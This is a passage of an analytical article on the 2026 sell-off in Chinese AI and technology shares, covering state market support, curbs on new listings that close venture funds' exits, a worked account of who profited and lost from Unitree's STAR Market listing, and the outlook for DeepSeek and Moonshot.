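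The timing also points to causes within China, at least at first. The STAR 50 had lost a fifth of its value by early August and nearly two-fifths by mid-October. The worst day for American shares came later, on 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.6%. The next day the STAR 50 fell by as much as 5% before partly recovering, according to International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026). But a global sell-off in AI shares was already under way by October, when oil above $111 a barrel and US government bond yields near 5% were also pushing down share prices everywhere. High yields especially hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future.

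Several pressures fell mainly on Chinese companies. Demand at home was weak, and retail sales in July were only 0.6% higher than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). That month, the United States banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, and it was moving to keep Chinese optical parts out of its data centres. Shares in two makers of those parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fell about 60% from their peaks.

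Foreign investors also withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the Hong Kong trading link in the third quarter, more than half of what they had put in during the second. That is less than 3% of the $480 billion that the STAR 50 lost. A few sellers can lower the price of every share, but foreigners alone are unlikely to have caused a fall of this size.

Nobody seems to have separated these causes precisely. Most likely, Chinese technology shares began to fall because they had become too expensive by June, and the global sell-off then made the fall much worse.

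### What the state did to support prices

By mid-October, financial regulators had reportedly discussed ways to steady the market and urged state-backed investors to buy faster. They then made it much easier for companies to buy back their own shares and discouraged new listings and large share sales. Ma reports that in November Premier Li Qiang told a State Council meeting that stabilising the capital markets was the top priority for the rest of the year.

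Regulators also let investors borrow more. *China’s State Council meeting calls for greater role by ‘national team’* (Liu, 2026) reports that they cut the minimum margin to 80%, so an investor who puts up 80 yuan can borrow 100 to buy shares. This supports prices in the short run by adding buyers, but it also magnifies losses. If an investor with 80 yuan of shares borrows 100 to buy more, a 20% fall in the combined 180 yuan holding loses them 36 yuan, or 45% of their own money.

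The State Council returned to the subject on 27 November. It wanted larger dividends, more buybacks and more long-term money from insurers and pension funds, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). It also wanted Central Huijin, a state investment company, to act more like a market stabilisation fund. Central Huijin is the best-known member of the "national team", Chinese investors' name for the state-backed institutions that buy shares when prices fall.

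The promise of support raised prices at once. The STAR 50 rose by more than 12% during the session, as Xinhua's *Índice compuesto STAR de China se dispara un 12%* (2026) reported, and ChiNext closed 11.6% higher. But the selling continued. On 4 December alone, ChiNext lost 4.48% and more than 5,000 mainland shares fell, according to 东方财富网's *A股收评：创业板指午后跌幅扩大收跌4.48%，算力硬件股持续下挫 市场放量近4000亿元* (2026).

From early October to late November, companies and their major shareholders bought nearly 60 billion yuan of shares, and investors put nearly 800 billion yuan, net, into exchange-traded funds that hold shares (Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026)). The amount put into the funds is about eight times what the central government committed to its national venture capital guidance fund. Xinhua does not say how much of it came from the national team.

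When Central Huijin buys shares from a household at the current price, the household keeps the loss it has already made, but the state bears any later loss. The state can therefore take back a risk it had passed to the public, if a city's guidance fund sells its shares after a company lists and the central government buys them when prices fall.

### Why protecting prices closes the exit

Discouraging listings supports share prices because newly listed companies compete for investors' money. Chinese companies had raised $37 billion through mainland listings by mid-October, the most in three years. That is roughly 26 billion yuan a month, close to the 30 billion a month that companies and their major shareholders then spent buying shares. Postponing listings could therefore help existing share prices about as much as those purchases did.

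Restricting new listings hurts venture funds because most of their exits are listings, and a fund that can't list its companies has few other ways to get cash. Discouraging large share sales also hurts funds whose companies have listed but which still need to sell their shares.

At the end of the summer, investors could still cash out through stock market listings. On 28 August, bankers denied rumours that the exchanges had tightened their scrutiny of unprofitable companies. They said rejections had become more common because more weak companies were applying (Yicai Global's *Investment Bankers Deny Rumors of Tighter IPO Scrutiny for Unprofitable Firms*). A few days later, the AI chipmaker Enflame priced a STAR Market listing to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). By November, officials had reversed direction, five months after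 they opened the STAR Market to developers of large AI models.

Regulators do not appear to have announced a complete halt to new listings, and a few months' delay would do little harm. A longer delay could bring back the redemption claims that followed the slowdown of August 2023. For example, if a founder owes a fund 140 million yuan on a 100 million yuan investment at 8% simple interest, and the fund waits through a two-year pause before it claims, the debt grows to 156 million yuan. Meanwhile, a 40% fall in the market value of similar companies could reduce the value of the stake the founder must buy back, through no fault of the company's.

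The state therefore wants high share prices, so that savers will buy, and many new listings, so that AI companies can raise money and funds can cash out. When the market falls, officials have to choose between the two, and in the autumn of 2026 they mostly put share prices ahead of new listings.

### The flower game at Unitree

Unitree listed on 19 August, seven weeks after the STAR 50 peaked. Its prospectus shows what many investors paid for their stakes, so the shares can be traced from one owner to the next.

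Unitree's first outside investor, Yin Fangming, paid 2 million yuan for 15% of the company soon after its founding in 2016, which valued it at about 13 million yuan. Sequoia China first invested in December 2019, at a valuation of 150 million yuan, and the technology companies and state funds followed. The last private round, in June 2025, valued the company at 12.7 billion yuan. Its listing price of 150.80 yuan a share valued it at 61 billion yuan (智东西's *宇树IPO，捧出90后千万富豪天团，王兴、雷军赚翻了* (2026)).

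Some holders sold part of their stakes early. In 2024, an affiliate of the venture firm Shunwei sold about $10 million of its Unitree shares to Meituan, according to 中新经纬's *宇树上市，美团、红杉、经纬创投、顺为赚了数十倍，中小机构斩获上百倍* (2026). The affiliate kept a large stake, but in hindsight it sold those shares far too soon.

About 9.78 million accounts applied for the Unitree shares set aside for individual investors, and only 0.018% of applications succeeded. The offer price already looked high at 219 times Unitree's earnings, against an average of about 38 for makers of general machinery. 金融界's *宇树科技上市首日收涨460%* (2026) reports that the shares opened at 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading and closed at 845. At the opening price, Unitree was worth 445 billion yuan, or roughly 1,600 times the same earnings.

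Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, more than any other company, and made a profit. But its revenue growth slowed from 335% in 2025 to 49% in the first half of 2026.

By mid-October the shares had lost about half their value from the August high. Late that month, even after a strong recovery, they were still down almost half since the listing, which probably put the price between about 420 yuan (half the first day's close) and 550 yuan (half the opening price). The price may have changed considerably since then, because the whole market fell further in November and then partly recovered.

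The table shows what 100 yuan invested at each stage would have been worth at those two prices. Sequoia's and Meituan's prices are averages across several purchases, calculated from the costs and share counts in 财联社's *宇树上市造富，天使投资人回报超800倍* (2026). The June 2025 price is the 12.7 billion yuan valuation divided by the number of shares just before the listing.

| Buyer | Price per share | Worth at 420 yuan | Worth at 550 yuan |
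|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia China, 2019 to 2025 | 3.9 yuan | 10,700 yuan | 14,000 yuan |
| Meituan, 2024 and 2025 | 12 yuan | 3,500 yuan | 4,600 yuan |
| Investors in the June 2025 round | 35 yuan | 1,200 yuan | 1,600 yuan |
| Buyers at the listing price | 150.80 yuan | 280 yuan | 365 yuan |
| Buyers at the first day's close | 845 yuan | 50 yuan | 65 yuan |
| Buyers at the first day's high | 1,100 yuan | 38 yuan | 50 yuan |

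Every investor who bought before trading began was still well ahead, including the state funds. Even the late private investors, supposedly the most at risk of being left with overpriced shares, had made at least twelve times their money on paper. Unitree's shares would have to fall by about 97% from their high before the June 2025 investors lost anything. The losses fell on members of the public, and the funds that invest for them, who bought on the open market in August.

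Many of those buyers paid other investors, not Unitree. About 30 million shares, or 7.44% of the total, could be traded at first, according to 董 in *宇树科技上市首日高开630%，中一签赚近50w，市值超4400亿*. On the first day, 85% of them changed hands for 23.2 billion yuan (上游新闻, *上市首日股价收涨460%！“人形机器人第一股”宇树科技登陆科创板*, 2026), which works out at an average of about 900 yuan a share.

Mainland rules stop investors from selling shares on the day they buy them, so nearly all the sellers must have got their shares at the offer price. They made about 19 billion yuan in a day, compared with the 6.1 billion Unitree raised from the whole offering. Individuals who won the share lottery held about a third of the tradable shares, and professional institutions held nearly all the rest, judging by the allocations in 证券时报's *宇树科技将于8月19日科创板上市 发行价150.80元/股* (2026). The largest gains that day therefore probably went to institutions,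 some of which manage ordinary people's savings.

At 420 to 550 yuan, the shares traded on the first day were worth 9 to 12 billion yuan less than their buyers had paid. That loss, which is larger than the sum Unitree raised to build robots, is shared between the first-day buyers and anyone who bought the shares from them at a high price in the following weeks.

The early investors can't sell before August 2027, so their gains are still on paper. Apart from the founder's holding of about 121 million shares, existing investors and staff own roughly 240 million, which they bought cheaply. That is eight times the number that could trade at first, and if many of these holders sell at once, the price could fall much further.

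This is also why totals for the market's losses can mislead. A fall from 1,100 to 550 yuan takes 222 billion yuan off Unitree's market value, but only about 16.5 billion of that is on shares the public could buy. Most of the other 206 billion is a reduction in the paper profits of the founder, staff and early investors. Most STAR Market companies listed years ago and have more tradable shares, so the gap between total and public losses will usually be smaller. Still, the public must have lost far less than $480 billion.

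Early buyers in other recent listings also still had a profit. In mid-October CXMT was 27% below its highest price since listing, but shares bought at the offer price were still worth at least four times what they cost. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX had each lost about half their market value since the end of June.

### Private funding, buybacks and planned listings

DeepSeek raised about twice as much in the autumn as in June, and at a higher valuation, even though the STAR 50 had by then lost around two-fifths of its value. This is the best evidence on private funding after the fall, and it shows that investors were still willing to pay a high price for the most sought-after model maker.

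The same may not be true of other companies. DeepSeek's founder could dictate the terms, and autumn share prices mattered less to the June investors because they could not sell for five years. A robot start-up whose investors hoped to sell soon after a listing in 2027 is in a much worse position. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for AI funding since September, so the average company's experience is still unknown.

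There is no good count of how many funds have demanded their money back under redemption clauses since the summer. These clauses are so common that a long pause in listings would very likely bring more buyback claims, but a few months is too short for the effect to show because investors usually negotiate before they sue.

The plans for Moonshot to list in Hong Kong by early 2027, and possibly for DeepSeek to list on the STAR Market later that year, mostly predate the worst of the fall. There is little public evidence of whether either company has changed them.

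Moonshot has a more urgent problem than DeepSeek. A Hong Kong listing would avoid the mainland exchanges' restrictions, but AI shares have fallen there too, and the Hang Seng AI index lost 4% on 6 November. If Moonshot lists below the $35 billion valuation at which it raised money in July, the investors in that round will hold shares worth less than they paid. It raised more than $3.5 billion in that round, so it can wait, but waiting keeps funds that invested earlier from cashing out. DeepSeek has more time, and officials may have relaxed their restrictions by 2027.

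### Yardeni's warning and the reply to it

Yardeni Research, an American investment research firm, argued in November that China's AI bubble had already burst. It was mainly concerned about how a long slump would affect the government's economic plans. Property makes up roughly 70% of Chinese household wealth, and property prices have fallen for years. Xi Jinping wants savers to put more money into shares, which would help fund AI companies and give households a new way to build wealth.

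Yardeni wrote in the note, which Ma summarises, that "to keep AI funding flowing, Xi needs a buoyant stock market." If the market stays weak, AI companies may have to turn to the state, and Yardeni thinks the industry could end up inside state-owned companies. That would push out private firms and break a long-standing promise to shrink the state sector.

Yardeni has good reason to doubt that households will keep buying. Many remember the crash of 2015, and people who bought Unitree at 1,100 yuan have probably become more cautious. The Shanghai Composite is still below its peak of October 2007, although China's economy has grown nearly sixfold since then. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, called the rally a "speculative crazy bull" and said the bubble was now bursting.

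The second half of the argument is weaker. State companies were only minority investors in DeepSeek's autumn round, and the large technology groups pay for most of their own AI. Rhodium Group expects extra state money to go mainly to chips, so a struggling model maker may be more likely to close or sell itself to a technology group than become part of a state company. In chips, where the state already supplies much of the money, what Yardeni warned about had largely happened before the fall.

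Wang's argument suggests that an industry can keep growing after its investors have lost money, as electric cars did in China and the internet did in America. A lower share price also doesn't reduce the cash that companies such as Unitree and CXMT have already raised by selling shares.

In late November the STAR 50 was close to its level at the end of March, when funding for AI start-ups was already surging. A return to March's prices alone should not make it impossible to raise money. But investors who hope to resell care about where prices are going, and in March they could expect prices to rise.

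The fall does more harm to companies that still need to sell shares. If the share price halves, a company has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which further dilutes its existing owners. Unitree is profitable and can avoid this. Most independent model makers lose money and can't put off raising more for long, and their earlier investors also need the listings that officials are now discouraging. During their shakeout, electric car makers had revenue from sales, supported by buyers' rebates. A model maker with little revenue depends much more on new investment, so the car industry's survival is only partly reassuring.
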